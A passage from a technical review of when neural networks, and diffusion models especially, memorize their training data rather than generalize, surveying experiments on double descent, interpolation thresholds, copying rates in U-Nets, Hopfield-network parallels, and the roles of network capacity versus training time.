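Geiger and colleagues also argue, but do not prove, that training must succeed if there are at least four parameters per example. Training can get stuck only at a point from which no direction leads downhill. Near the threshold, about half of the p directions, one for each parameter, would curve downhill if no examples blocked them. The kinks in the ReLU units block nearly a quarter of the p directions, which leaves at least a quarter for the examples to block. Each example that misses the margin can block only one direction, so fewer than p/4 examples cannot block them all. The measured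 threshold was about 11 times higher than p/4 examples.

The threshold also depended on how long the networks trained. With another common loss, short training runs never fitted the larger datasets, whatever the network's size. As training lengthened, the threshold approached a line where n is proportional to p. The boundary that Bonnaire and colleagues traced for diffusion models also moves towards larger n with longer training.

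Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, repeated the measurement with handwritten digits and the true labels "odd" and "even". The networks needed far fewer parameters to fit these labels than to fit random data. The required number also grew more slowly than n and may level off. If it does, a network above that size can fit the true labels of any number of digits, and so has no interpolation threshold for this task. In networks with five hidden layers, test error peaked sharply at the threshold, and early stopping removed the peak.

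### Storing points or features

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked inside a small network to see what it stores on either side of the peak. The network in Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, is not a classifier. Its task is to compress an input to a few numbers and then reconstruct it:

h = W·x, followed by x' = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

Each input x is a list of 10,000 features, only about ten of which are nonzero. In the main experiments, h has just two numbers, which cannot hold 10,000 features, so the network can reconstruct only part of its input.

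When the training set was small, the network stored individual examples. The values of h for the training examples formed a regular polygon in the plane, with one example at each corner, while the features formed no clear pattern. When the training set was large, five of the features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest. The test loss had a bump at intermediate training set sizes, although the data contained no wrong labels.

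With exact arithmetic, the network could store any number of examples on a polygon if they had equal length and shared no features, so this switch does not mark a limit on what the network can represent. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose experiments appear alongside the paper, found that changing how often features occur moved the point of the switch, but changing the weight decay did not. The networks switched once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set.

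Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) later corrected part of this account. At intermediate dataset sizes, the original networks had stored neither clear examples nor clear features because optimization had failed. With better training, memorizing gives the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, and learning features does beyond that. Above about 1,000 examples, the inputs begin to share features, and the memorizing network stores clusters of similar examples instead of single ones.

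The original networks had already learned features at around 10,000 examples, about one-fiftieth of the number that a comparison of training losses would predict. Estimating the limit of memorization from those networks' behavior would therefore have given a figure that was far too low. Anthropic expects such failures to be less common in realistic networks, because they result from squeezing everything into so few numbers.

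Jermyn also repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. The network stored it alongside four features, in the place a fifth feature would normally have taken. So a network that has learned general features can still memorize an example that occurs often enough.

### The parameter-counting objection

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the peak depends on how experimenters add parameters. They re-examined Belkin and colleagues' experiments on decision trees, boosting (which adds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors) and linear regression. A single tree can have at most one leaf per training example, so Belkin and colleagues added further parameters by averaging over more trees. The peak appeared exactly where they switched from larger trees to more trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching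 earlier.

A similar change occurs in linear regression, though it is harder to see. Once p exceeds n, the solution with the smallest weights is the same as ordinary least squares on n combinations of the features. Adding features then only improves these combinations, without adding coefficients to fit. When Curth and colleagues varied the number of combinations separately from the number of features, they could move the peak or produce several. Some of their models had a second descent without ever fitting the training set.

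They propose to count effective parameters instead. In all three methods, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the effective number of parameters is n times the average sum of the squared weights. For example, a method that averages the labels of the five nearest training examples gives each a weight of 1/5. The squares add up to 1/5, so with 100 training examples the method has 20 effective parameters. When measured on new inputs, this number does not rise once the model passes the threshold, and plotting test error against it turns double descent back into a U-shaped curve.

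Part of this result follows from how the effective number is defined. For the Gaussian features in the table above, the effective number on new inputs is exactly n times the multiple of the noise variance, so it peaks where the error does. It is about 1,000 at p = 90 and 101 at p = 200. A plot of the error against this number can therefore hardly show a separate peak.

Other researchers agree that the raw parameter count is misleading but disagree on what should replace it. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) had already explained double descent by effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine well. Curth and colleagues object that in linear regression, effective dimensionality does not fall once p exceeds n. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) holds that it does fall, because the signal spreads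 over more parameters and the data determine each one less strongly.

Curth and colleagues left the question open for deep networks. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applies their measure to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and finds that larger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions for new inputs. The objection is weaker when the network stays the same and only the dataset grows, as in the translation experiments.

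It also does not change the interpolation threshold, since how we count a model's parameters does not affect whether the model fits its training set. But if peaks can appear elsewhere, a peak in test error is weak evidence of where the threshold lies. The jamming experiments are better evidence because they measure the training loss directly.

### How the interpolation threshold relates to n*(p)

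The interpolation threshold and n*(p) are both the largest training set that a network of a given size can fit. They differ in which solutions count and in what the network has to fit:

| Limit | Solutions that count | What the network must fit |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity for random labels | Any setting of the parameters | Labels that follow no rule |
| Effective model complexity | Those that one training procedure reaches | The labels of the task, including any errors |
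| n*(p) for a diffusion model | Any setting of the parameters | The empirical score |

For the same labels and tolerance, the EMC cannot exceed what the architecture can represent, but it can exceed the architecture's capacity for random labels. For example, a linear unit with 1,000 weights can fit any number of examples whose labels follow a linear rule, so its EMC is infinite under a training procedure that finds the rule. The same unit can fit only about 2,000 random labels. Zero training error therefore indicates memorization only when the labels follow no rule.

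Fitting every example also has different consequences for a classifier, because the training labels fix its output only at the training images. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same random labels, and the networks agreed on nearly all the training images but disagreed on new ones. With true labels, this freedom between the training images lets a large classifier fit every example and still generalize.

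A diffusion model has less freedom, because its loss covers all the noisy versions of each example. Accordingly, in the random-feature model of George and colleagues, test error shows double descent with one noise draw per example but stays high past p = n with unlimited draws. Researchers have also begun to study double descent in diffusion models themselves, as in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026).

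A larger network can move a classifier past its double descent peak and lower its test error, but it makes a diffusion model trained to the end on the same number of examples more likely to copy them.

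## Image experiments that vary dataset size and network size

Yoon and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a diffusion model generalizes when it fails to memorize, and that it fails to memorize when the training set is large and the network is comparatively narrow. They also suggested that one model can copy images of some classes and generate new images of others. Researchers test the proposal by training many networks on subsets of one image collection and counting the copies each network generates. In these experiments, copying consistently fades as the training set grows, and wider networks keep copying at larger training set sizes. It is much less clear whether a lack of capacity is the cause.

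### Agreement between networks trained on different images

By definition, a network whose training set is larger than n*(p) learns a function that is approximately independent of that set. Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023) tested for this independence in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They trained two denoising networks on non-overlapping sets of images. When the sets were large enough, the two networks learned nearly the same score function. Because the sets had no images in common, this shared function could not depend much on the details of any one image. The networks also generated high-quality images that differed from the training images.

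The test works only because the two training sets do not overlap. Gu and colleagues note that different diffusion models often turn the same starting noise into very similar images, even when they memorize. Two models that copy the same training set would therefore produce similar images for that reason alone.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also examined how the networks remove noise, and found that they represent an image through oscillating patterns along its contours and across its uniform areas. The networks do this even after training on kinds of images for which other patterns would work better, so the tendency comes at least partly from the networks themselves. This helps explain what a network learns when it doesn't copy its training images, but not why it stopped copying them, because a network with plenty of spare capacity could learn the same function if its training ended early.

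### Effective model memorization

Gu and colleagues put a number on the point where copying fades. They define effective model memorization (EMM) as

EMM = the largest n for which at least 90% of the generated images are copies

with the percentage averaged over training sets of n images. Like the effective model complexity of a classifier, the EMM depends on the data, the network and the training procedure together. The cutoff of 90% is a choice. A stricter cutoff generally gives a smaller EMM, but the paper's comparisons come out the same way.

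Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 pixels square and in color, so d = 3,072. Gu and colleagues trained a new U-Net for each training set size. Every run made 40,000 passes through its training set, ten times as many as the standard recipe for this model. They generated 10,000 images at intervals during training and recorded the highest share of copies.

With 1,000 training images, 92% of the generated images were copies. The share fell to 61% with 2,000 images, 35% with 3,000, 17% with 4,000 and 9% with 5,000. The EMM of this default network is therefore about 1,000 images.

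The EMM is an approximate lower limit on n*(p), because a network that copies from n images must have the capacity to do so. It is approximate because the 90% refers to generated images rather than training images. In the mixture model of Buchanan and colleagues, for example, a denoiser that has stored 160 of 180 examples generates only copies.

### Width and depth

Gu and colleagues widened the U-Net in steps and found that the EMM rose each time. The widest network, with 219 million parameters, had an EMM of about 5,000. The parameter count grows with the square of the width, so the default network, which is 2.5 times narrower, has about 35 million.

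In the random-feature model, the threshold is one trained weight per number in the training set. The table applies the same count to the U-Nets.

| Network | Parameters | EMM | Images at one parameter per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | about 35 million | about 1,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2.5 times wider | 219 million | about 5,000 | about 71,000 |
| Default width, six times as many blocks | 138 million | 1,000 to 2,000 | about 45,000 |

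The EMM is 14 times smaller than the count predicts for the widest network and 11 times smaller for the default network. Between these two networks, the EMM grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters, as a capacity limit would imply. The shortfall might mean that a U-Net can use only a small part of its parameters for storage, or that the networks had capacity left when training ended.

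The results for depth favor the second explanation, at least for deep networks. Gu and colleagues raised the number of residual blocks at each resolution from 2 to 12. The EMM increased up to 6 blocks and then decreased. In networks twice as wide, the share of copies rose and fell several times as the number of blocks increased.

A residual block adds a correction to its input, so a block with zero correction passes its input through unchanged. A deeper U-Net can therefore represent essentially everything that a shallower one of the same width can, and its capacity should not be lower. If it copies less, training must have failed to find the copying solution. Gu and colleagues warn that training may fail in even deeper networks.

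Design details that hardly change the parameter count also affect copying. A diffusion network needs to know the noise level of its input, which the default U-Net receives as a fixed set of waves. When Gu and colleagues replaced these with waves of random frequencies, copying dropped significantly. They also varied the skip connections, which carry information from the early layers of a U-Net directly to the late ones. The default network has nine. When they kept only one and trained on 1,000 images, the share of copies ranged from about 0% to over 90%, depending on which connection they kept. Keeping a single connection at the full resolution of 32 by 32 pixels was enough to produce over 90% copies.

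Strong weight decay reduced copying from 92% to 14% on 1,000 images without removing any parameters. The generated images also became much less like the training images as a group, so this network may have learned less overall. Baptista and colleagues test a shortage of parameters alongside other regularizers, both on simple low-dimensional distributions and on images. They note that neural networks often regularize themselves in practice, but that nobody understands well how this happens.

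### Resolution and variety

If capacity limits how many numbers a network can store, the network should be able to store more images when the images are smaller. Gu and colleagues shrank the CIFAR-10 photographs and a set of face photographs and measured the EMM again, using the same network for each collection. The last column shows the EMM multiplied by the size of one image.

| Images | Numbers per image | EMM | Numbers in total |
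|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | about 1,000 | 3.1 million |
| CIFAR-10, 16 × 16 | 768 | just over 4,000 | 3.1 million |
| CIFAR-10, 8 × 8 | 192 | about 8,000 | 1.5 million |
| Faces, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 500 to 1,000 | 6 to 12 million |
| Faces, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | about 4,000 | 12 million |
| Faces, 16 × 16 | 768 | 8,000 to 10,000 | 6 to 8 million |

Within each collection, image size varies by a factor of 16, but the total varies by only about a factor of two. This is some of the paper's best evidence for a limit on stored information. The total is lowest for the smallest CIFAR-10 images, perhaps because neighboring pixels in a large photograph resemble each other, so each one adds less information.

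The networks memorized about four times as many faces as CIFAR-10 photographs at 32 × 32 pixels, and about twice as many at 16 × 16. Faces are more alike than pictures of trucks, frogs and airplanes, so they should take less capacity to store. However, the face networks trained with smaller batches and so took twice as many steps per pass, which could account for part of the difference.

The number of CIFAR-10 classes had little effect on copying. With 1,000 training images, 94.6% of generated images were copies when the training images came from two classes, and 92.3% were when they came from five. Adding photographs of ImageNet's 123 kinds of dog lowered the EMM for dogs only slightly.

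### Copying from 50,000 images with random labels

Before measuring any EMM, Gu and colleagues trained a standard model with about 56 million parameters on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The model generated no copies of these photographs at any point in training. Gu and colleagues suspected that the network lacked the capacity to memorize so many images. If storing each number in an image took one parameter, the network would have room for only about 18,000 images.

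Gu and colleagues then trained conditional models, which receive a label along with the noisy image. With 5,000 photographs, the true class labels raised the share of generated images that were copies from 9% to 23%. Random labels raised it about as much, so the labels did not have to describe the images to increase copying. Copying rose further as the number of different random labels grew. It exceeded 90% with 1,000 labels and reached 99.7% with a different label for every photograph.

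Finally, they gave each of the 50,000 photographs its own label and trained the standard model again. Within 12,000 passes, more than 65% of the generated images were copies. The same model without labels generated no copies after 12,000 passes.

The labels contain no information about what an image looks like, but they narrow down which image it is. For a given label, the ideal denoiser averages only over the training images with that label. With 1,000 labels for 5,000 photographs, it averages over about five images. If each image has a unique label, the best guess is always that image, however noisy the input. The network then only has to look up the image, whereas without labels it has to work out from the noisy input which of the 50,000 images is the likely source.

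The original result of 0% therefore did not by itself show that the network lacked capacity. If each label reproduces its own photograph, the labelled network stored near-copies of more than 32,000 images, well above the 18,000 that the parameter count allows. The labelled model has extra parameters because an embedding layer gives each label its own list of trained numbers, but each list would need almost 900 numbers to make up the difference. Near-copies also need less storage than exact copies, so one parameter per stored number is not a strict limit.

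The experiment does not prove that the unlabelled network could have copied from 50,000 images. Recognizing the source of a noisy image may itself take capacity, so n*(p) for the unlabelled network could still be far below 50,000. The labels make the target easier to represent and may also make it easier to learn, so the increase in copying does not show whether capacity or training had limited copying without them.

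### Outputs that repeat without being copies

The share of copies does not show what a model generates instead as its training set grows. In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) looked for an intermediate stage that physicists know from Hopfield networks. These networks store patterns as low points of an energy function. A network that starts from a damaged pattern moves to lower energy until it reaches the stored one. When a Hopfield network holds too many patterns, new low points appear that match none of them. Physicists call these spurious states and long treated them as errors. In classical Hopfield networks, they often combine several stored patterns.

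To find such states in a diffusion model, Pham and colleagues generated four times as many images as the training set contained and sorted them into three types:

- A memorized image is very close to a training image.
- A spurious image is not close to any training image but has a near-duplicate among the other generated images.
- A generalized image has no near-duplicate in either set.

The reasoning is that a model generates the same image repeatedly only if many starting points lead to it. For example, a model trained on pictures of clothing repeatedly generated the same one-sleeved shirt, although the training shirts had two sleeves or none.

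Spurious images were rare with small and large training sets and most common in between, where models were shifting from memorizing to generalizing. Pham's 2026 doctoral thesis, which contains the current form of this work, reports a peak share of about 4% on CIFAR-10. Doubling the number of generated images raised this to about 6%, because a larger collection contains more duplicates, so the true share is uncertain. Pham also chose the cutoffs for "close" by inspecting images at each training set size.

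The thesis's abstract describes spurious states as blends of stored examples, but its discussion requires only that a spurious state attract nearby inputs, whether or not it is a blend. The sorting test detects repetition, so it cannot establish that an image is a blend.

### The comparison with Hopfield networks

The formal link between the two kinds of model goes through the empirical score. In newer versions of the Hopfield network, called dense associative memories, the energy at a point x can take the form

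E(x) = −(1/β) · log[exp(−β‖x − x_1‖²) + … + exp(−β‖x − x_n‖²)]

where x_1 to x_n are the stored patterns and β sets how sharply the network separates them. If the training images take the place of the patterns, a = 1 and β = 1/(2σ²), the downhill direction of this energy is the direction of the empirical score. Removing noise then corresponds to recalling a memory.

With two stored numbers, 0 and 1, the energy has two low points when the noise level σ is below 0.5, one near each number. When σ is 0.5 or more, it has a single low point at 0.5, which is a spurious state because it matches neither number. As σ goes to zero, every stored pattern gets its own low point, no matter how many patterns there are, so the exact energy has no storage limit at the end of generation. If a trained network settles on spurious images there, it must be because it has not matched the empirical score.

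The connections between neurons limit how many patterns a classical Hopfield network can store. Under Hebb's rule, 1,000 neurons can store about 140 random patterns. That is 140,000 values of +1 or −1 in about 500,000 distinct connections, or about 3.6 connections per value. The default U-Net in Gu and colleagues' experiments had about 11 parameters per stored pixel value. The comparison is loose, because a pixel value can take 256 levels and a near-copy does not have to reproduce them exactly.

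The two kinds of network also behave differently past their limits. A Hopfield network with random patterns loses all of them at once, but the share of the U-Nets' outputs that were copies fell gradually, from 92% to 9%, as the training set grew from 1,000 to 5,000 images. Pham points to a closer parallel in recent work on Hopfield networks whose patterns share an underlying structure. When such a network is given more patterns than its limit, it can form new valleys near examples it has never stored while keeping the old ones.

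A small experiment in the thesis suggests that spurious states can appear even when a network has plenty of parameters. The training data were points on a circle in the plane. With two points, the model memorized both, and with 1,000 it learned the whole circle. Spurious states first appeared with nine points, or 18 numbers. The network was 256 units wide, so a single layer has 65,536 weights. It could hardly have been too small for nine points, and it trained for 800,000 steps. Spurious images may therefore mark the start of generalization but not n*(p). Pham does not claim that they cause generalization, and notes that the theory assumes a network able to learn the empirical score, while real networks are finite.

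### Fixed passes and fixed steps

For the thesis, Pham trained networks of three widths on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of churches. On both datasets, the widest network had four times as many parameters as the narrowest. The training set size at which spurious images were most common rose from about 2,600 to 5,900 on CIFAR-10, but only from about 4,900 to 6,100 on the churches. If this boundary were a capacity limit proportional to the number of parameters, it should also have risen fourfold.

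The shift is probably smaller partly because every CIFAR-10 network trained for the same 500,000 steps, with 128 images per step. This is about 25,000 passes through a dataset of 2,600 images, but only 11,000 through one of 5,900. Each image gets less training as the dataset grows, so copying would fade even in a network with unlimited capacity.

Gu and colleagues fixed the number of passes through the training set, so their runs on 5,000 images had five times as many steps as those on 1,000. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the number of steps needed for memorization is proportional to n, the number of training images. If training time were the only limit, the default U-Net should have produced about the same share of copies with 5,000 images as with 1,000, but the share fell to a tenth. The cause could be a lack of capacity, or slower learning near the threshold, where memorization time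 in the random-feature model grows faster than n.

In the same paper, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on small sets of photographs from ten classes, stopping each run after it had processed 400,000 images, counting repeats. When they trained the whole denoising network and put class names in the prompts, 47% of the generated images were copies if the training set had 400 photographs, and 0.2% if it had 2,000. The decline is weak evidence about capacity because the network saw each photograph 1,000 times in the smaller set and only 200 times in the larger one.

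Another experiment used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, whose size depends on a number called the rank. With 500 photographs and class names in the prompts, the share of copies was 0% at rank 16, 0.25% at rank 256 and 2.1% at rank 1,024, compared with 39% when the whole network was trained. Copying thus increases with the number of trainable parameters even when the network stays the same. But the runs do not show whether the small matrices lacked the capacity to memorize the photographs or only learned them more slowly.

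According to Marion and Wu, the architecture determines which functions are available and the optimizer selects one of them. Widening a network changes both, so a sweep with a fixed training budget cannot distinguish larger capacity from faster memorization. It can show that a network of a given size is able to copy from a given number of images, which gives a lower bound on n*(p). An upper bound would require at least training each network until its share of copies stopped rising. Even then the optimizer might be stuck, as it probably was in the deepest U-Nets.

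## Whether lack of capacity or lack of training time prevents copying

To tell whether a lack of capacity or a lack of training time prevents copying, researchers have recorded when diffusion models start to produce good samples during training and when copies of training examples first appear.

### Generalization time and memorization time

Bonnaire and colleagues measured both times, in training steps, for U-Nets trained on small grayscale photographs of faces. The generalization time is when sample quality, measured by FID, is best. The memorization time is when the share of copies first rises above zero.

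For a network with 4 million parameters, the generalization time was about 100,000 steps at every training set size. The memorization time grew in proportion to the number of photographs, at about 300 steps per photograph. With 1,024 photographs, none of the samples were copies after 190,000 steps, but 47% were after 1.62 million steps.

At low noise, the training and test losses are almost identical at first. Later the training loss keeps falling while the test loss rises, and the time when they diverge is also proportional to n. Copies consistently appear some time after this divergence, because the network has to come quite close to the empirical score before its samples match training examples.

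The longest run, which used 32,768 photographs and lasted 11 million steps, was too short to establish that the training set was larger than n*(p). Its test loss stayed close to its training loss to the end, but at 300 steps per photograph, copying would begin only at about 9.8 million steps, shortly before the run ended. The training set may well have been larger than n*(p), since it contains more than eight numbers for every parameter in the network.

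Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the width W of the network. Widths of 16, 32 and 64 give about 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. Wider networks reached both points sooner, in inverse proportion to their width:

generalization time ≈ 3,000,000 / W

memorization time ≈ 9,600 × n / W

The second constant follows from the 300 steps per photograph at W = 32. The two times are equal at about 310 photographs, whatever the width. With fewer photographs, a network starts to copy before its samples are good. Training on more photographs leaves time to stop after the samples are good and before copying starts.

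The memorization time was again proportional to n/W in a fully connected network with about 100,000 parameters, trained on points from two Gaussian clusters in eight dimensions.

### A boundary that moves with training time

For each network, Bonnaire and colleagues found the smallest training set that yields no copies at one, three and eight times the generalization time. This boundary rose with training time. By the formulas above, it is roughly 310, 940 and 2,500 photographs.

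As long as the memorization time is proportional to n, the boundary rises in proportion to training time without levelling off. If there is a finite threshold, the memorization time must stop being proportional to n near it, as happens in the random-feature model. Bonnaire and colleagues expect the same for the U-Nets, but this can't be confirmed from three boundaries that are still rising.

The dependence on the number of parameters, p, is also unresolved. A capacity limit should rise with p, but under the formulas all three networks have the same boundary at a given multiple of the generalization time. Bonnaire and colleagues write that working out the full dependence would require testing many more model sizes.

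### Steps or passes

Larger training sets delay copying even when the network sees each photograph equally often. A network that sees 512 photographs per step returns to each one less often when the training set is larger, which could explain the delay. Bonnaire and colleagues removed this difference by using the whole set at every step, with training sets of 128 to 512 photographs, so that each photograph was used equally often over a given number of steps. The memorization time was still proportional to n, the size of the training set.

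An example's average weight per step does not depend on the batch size. Each step follows the average gradient of the examples in the batch. When the batch is the whole training set of n examples, each example has a weight of 1/n in that average. When the batch has B examples, a given example is in only a fraction B/n of the batches but has a weight of 1/B when it is, so its average weight per step is again 1/n.

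*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) confirmed this for a two-layer network trained on 128 random points. The memorization time was essentially the same whether each training step used 8 points or all 128.

When Marion and Wu trained U-Nets on CIFAR-10 with batches of 16 to 128 photographs, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before memorization began, as if memorization began after a fixed number of passes through the data. If that held for full batches, the memorization time would not depend on n, which contradicts the face experiment.

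The optimizer may account for part of the disagreement. Marion and Wu used Adam, which scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Small batches give noisy gradients, and the noise makes Adam take smaller steps in the useful direction. The face experiment used plain gradient descent with momentum. It remains unclear whether to measure training length in steps or in passes over the data, and the results of sweeps over n depend on that choice.

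### Why each example takes longer to learn in a larger set

Favero and colleagues explain the proportionality with a calculation for kernel methods, which describe very wide networks in lazy training. At low noise, the empirical score differs from the true score mainly in a small region around each training example, where the empirical score points towards that example with a strength of about 1/σ. They call each local pattern a scorelet. To copy an example, a network has to learn its scorelet.

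As in the random-feature model, the network learns each eigenvector at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. Only 1/n of the noisy training data lies around any one example, so the average eigenvalue for a scorelet is about σ^ν/n, leaving out a constant. The exponent ν depends on how smooth the kernel is. It is 1 for lazily trained ReLU networks and 2 for random features. This gives

memorization time ≥ (constant) × n/σ^ν

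The eigenvalues that matter for the true score do not shrink as n grows, so the generalization time stays the same.

The result is only a lower bound, because an average eigenvalue of σ^ν/n means that some part of the scorelet is learned at least that slowly. In simulations with a two-layer network of 8,192 units, the memorization time did grow as n/σ, even when the network was set up to learn its own features, a case the calculation does not cover. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (September 2026) points out that the matrix behind such calculations also exists for networks outside lazy training, and measures it there directly.

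Kernel methods of this kind have no capacity threshold, so the calculation shows that too little training time alone could prevent copying. It does not show whether a real network would also run out of capacity.

### Larger image models and text

Favero and colleagues trained U-Nets with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs. The memorization time was again roughly proportional to the number of photographs. A line fitted to runs with at most 2,048 photographs predicted the memorization time for 16,384 to within 12%. When they stopped the 16,384-photograph run at the memorization time, the network produced no copies and had its best FID, 5.4.

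When training ended after 262,144 steps, all the samples were copies for the smaller training sets, but only 1% were for the largest. The network had about 10 parameters for each number in the largest set. Gu and colleagues trained a U-Net with about 11 parameters per number, and 92% of its samples were copies. Their run made 40,000 passes through the data, while this one made about 2,000. Since the ratio of parameters to data was nearly the same, the difference in copying is more likely due to training time than to capacity.

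In the agreement test of Kadkhodaie and colleagues, two networks trained on separate images learn the same function. Favero and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces and generated images from the same noise throughout training. The images were nearly identical until the memorization time, then diverged as each network began to copy its own training set. Agreement between networks therefore does not show that they are too small to memorize.

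Memorization time also grows in proportion to n for text. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in characters replaced by a blank symbol, and generates text starting from blanks alone. Favero and colleagues trained one with 165 million parameters on 64 to 1,024 passages of 256 characters from Wikipedia. It first improved on new text and later reproduced training passages with a few letters wrong. They found the same proportionality when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on up to 8,192 captioned images.

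When data are scarce, a network stopped before it starts copying will not have learned all the rules behind its data. Favero and colleagues tested this with an artificial language in which a hidden symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of those into another pair, and so on. In one such language, with eight-symbol strings, a network needs about 4,096 examples to learn all the rules. Networks trained on fewer examples produced valid strings only once they were copying, while those trained on 16,384 produced valid new strings first and copies much later. In a language with more levels and too few examples, the network learned the rules for neighboring symbols but not those that hold the whole string together, so stopping it early gave strings that were correct in places but invalid as a whole.

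All these networks were very large relative to their training sets. The experiments show that a network with ample capacity can generalize for a long time before it copies, so a network does not have to be too small to memorize in order to generalize. None of the experiments approached a capacity limit, so they do not test whether one exists.

### Whether standard networks have the capacity to memorize

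Marion and Wu argue that networks in standard use have the capacity to memorize their training data, and that the question of why they don't is largely solved. Memorization time grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so memorizing a large dataset would take longer than any reasonable training run.

Marion and Wu's evidence comes from U-Nets with 3 million to 201 million parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs. The time before memorization began grew in proportion to the number of training photographs. Larger networks memorized sooner, but they also produced better samples before memorization began. Enlarging the network and enlarging the dataset therefore both improved the samples, whereas they should have had opposite effects if only the ratio of capacity to data mattered. They conclude that the path of training matters in a way that no simple argument about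 capacity captures.

The claim about capacity is plausible for CIFAR-10. Gu and colleagues found that a standard model trained with a different random label for each photograph reproduced most of the full set of 50,000, although the labels may have made the task easier.

The claim cannot be right in general for much larger datasets. A model with one billion parameters of 16 bits each, trained on two billion images, has 8 bits of storage per image, so no amount of training would let it store near-copies of them all. In practice, training would still end before this capacity limit mattered, because at the 300 steps per image that Bonnaire and colleagues measured for faces, copying would begin only after 600 billion steps.

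Marion and Wu's measure of memorization also weakens the evidence. They date the onset of memorization to when the test loss diverges from the training loss, but in the random-feature model a gap between the two losses remains even past the threshold. A gap shows that the network has learned something specific to its training set, but not that it has the capacity to copy the whole set.

Their results also give slight evidence of a capacity effect. Once copying had begun, the share of copies rose more slowly for larger training sets, even after Marion and Wu rescaled time to allow for the later onset. If more data only stretched the time axis, the rescaled curves should have risen at the same rate.

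Time and capacity may not be separate causes at all. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) compares memorization times across models and datasets using the fraction of capacity that the data fill:

f = K / (C × p)

K is the information in the dataset, in bits, and C is the number of bits the model can store per parameter. The number of passes needed to memorize different datasets fell roughly on a single curve when plotted against f. A small model takes longer to memorize a given dataset because the data fill more of its capacity. If diffusion models behave the same way, a run that ends before copying begins may have been too short because the network was nearly full.

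### Samples that get worse before they get better

Marion and Wu expected sample quality to improve until memorization began and then decline. In their main run, which used 2,048 photographs and a network with about 92 million parameters, the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again. The pattern was the same for training photographs and new ones, so it is not the double descent known from classifiers, where the peak is in the error on new data.

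During the middle stage, the network had a low training loss, but its samples were far from the real distribution. Marion and Wu suspected that the network learned to remove some amounts of noise faster than others, but the losses at separate noise levels showed no clear pattern, and they leave the effect unexplained. They point out a similar bump in Bonnaire and colleagues' results for 1,024 faces, but saw none in their own ImageNet experiments.

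Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues' theory of very wide networks includes a similar stage, but nobody has shown that the U-Nets go through it. Still, the effect makes a low training loss a poor guide to what a network generates.

### A narrow network that barely copies

*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) compares networks whose sizes differ far more. It uses the same kind of artificial language as Favero and colleagues, with strings of 16 symbols. About 6.4 billion strings are valid and the training set contains 20,000 distinct strings, so a generated string that matches a training string is almost certainly a copy.

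Within 4,000 passes through the data, the network of width 4,096, which has 409 million parameters, was copying more than 95% of its output strings from the training set. The network of width 256 was copying barely 10% after 100,000 passes. Both networks first learned to produce valid new strings.

Slower learning in narrow networks does not easily explain a gap this large. If memorization time were inversely proportional to width, as it was for the face networks, the narrow network would need 16 times as many passes as the wide one, or about 64,000, to reach 95%. It was trained for longer than that and still fell far short of 95%. The comparison is rough because the architecture, data and optimizer all differ from those of the face experiments. All the networks also used the same learning rate, which may not have suited each width equally well.

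Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call the narrow network underparametrized, but by a count of bits it had enough capacity to store the training set. Judging from the sizes of the wider networks, it had about 1.6 million parameters. It takes 33 bits to pick out one valid string from 6.4 billion, so the whole training set comes to about 650,000 bits, or 0.4 bits per parameter. If the network was past its threshold, a denoiser's threshold is far below what its parameters could hold as plain storage. Otherwise, even 100,000 passes were too few for the network to memorize the training set.

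The network had also stored more than the share of copies suggests. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues checked how often half-strings of eight symbols came from the training set, and corrected for matches that an honest sampler would produce by chance:

partial memorization = (observed share − chance share) / (1 − chance share)

For example, if 20% of the valid half-strings occur in the training set and 60% of the generated ones do, partial memorization is 0.5. The narrow network rarely produced whole copies but showed clear partial memorization, especially of half-strings built with the most common rule. A test that counts only whole copies can therefore miss much of what a small network has memorized.

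As copying began, the share of valid strings dropped temporarily, though less in larger networks. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that units which had encoded the rules of the language were being reused to store training strings. If so, limited capacity affects a network well before it is full, because new memories displace its knowledge of the rules.

Network size had a milder effect when the networks were trained on photographs of faces. A network with 63 million parameters began to copy later than one with 109 million, and its copying increased more slowly.

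### Learning rate and latent dimension

A network with ample capacity can also fail to memorize because its training steps are too large. Wu and colleagues prove this for two-layer ReLU networks and one-dimensional data. Like the theory of Liang and colleagues, the proof uses the fact that a larger learning rate η lets training settle only where the loss is less sharply curved. It adds two others:

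- Where the curvature is low, the slope of the learned score can change only so much across the data, by a total of about 1/(2η) when the loss is small.
- To come close to the empirical score at low noise, the slope has to change by a total of order 1/σ².

If the learning rate η is large compared with the squared noise level σ², these two requirements conflict, and training cannot settle close to the empirical score however long it runs. Halving the noise level reduces the largest usable learning rate to about a quarter.

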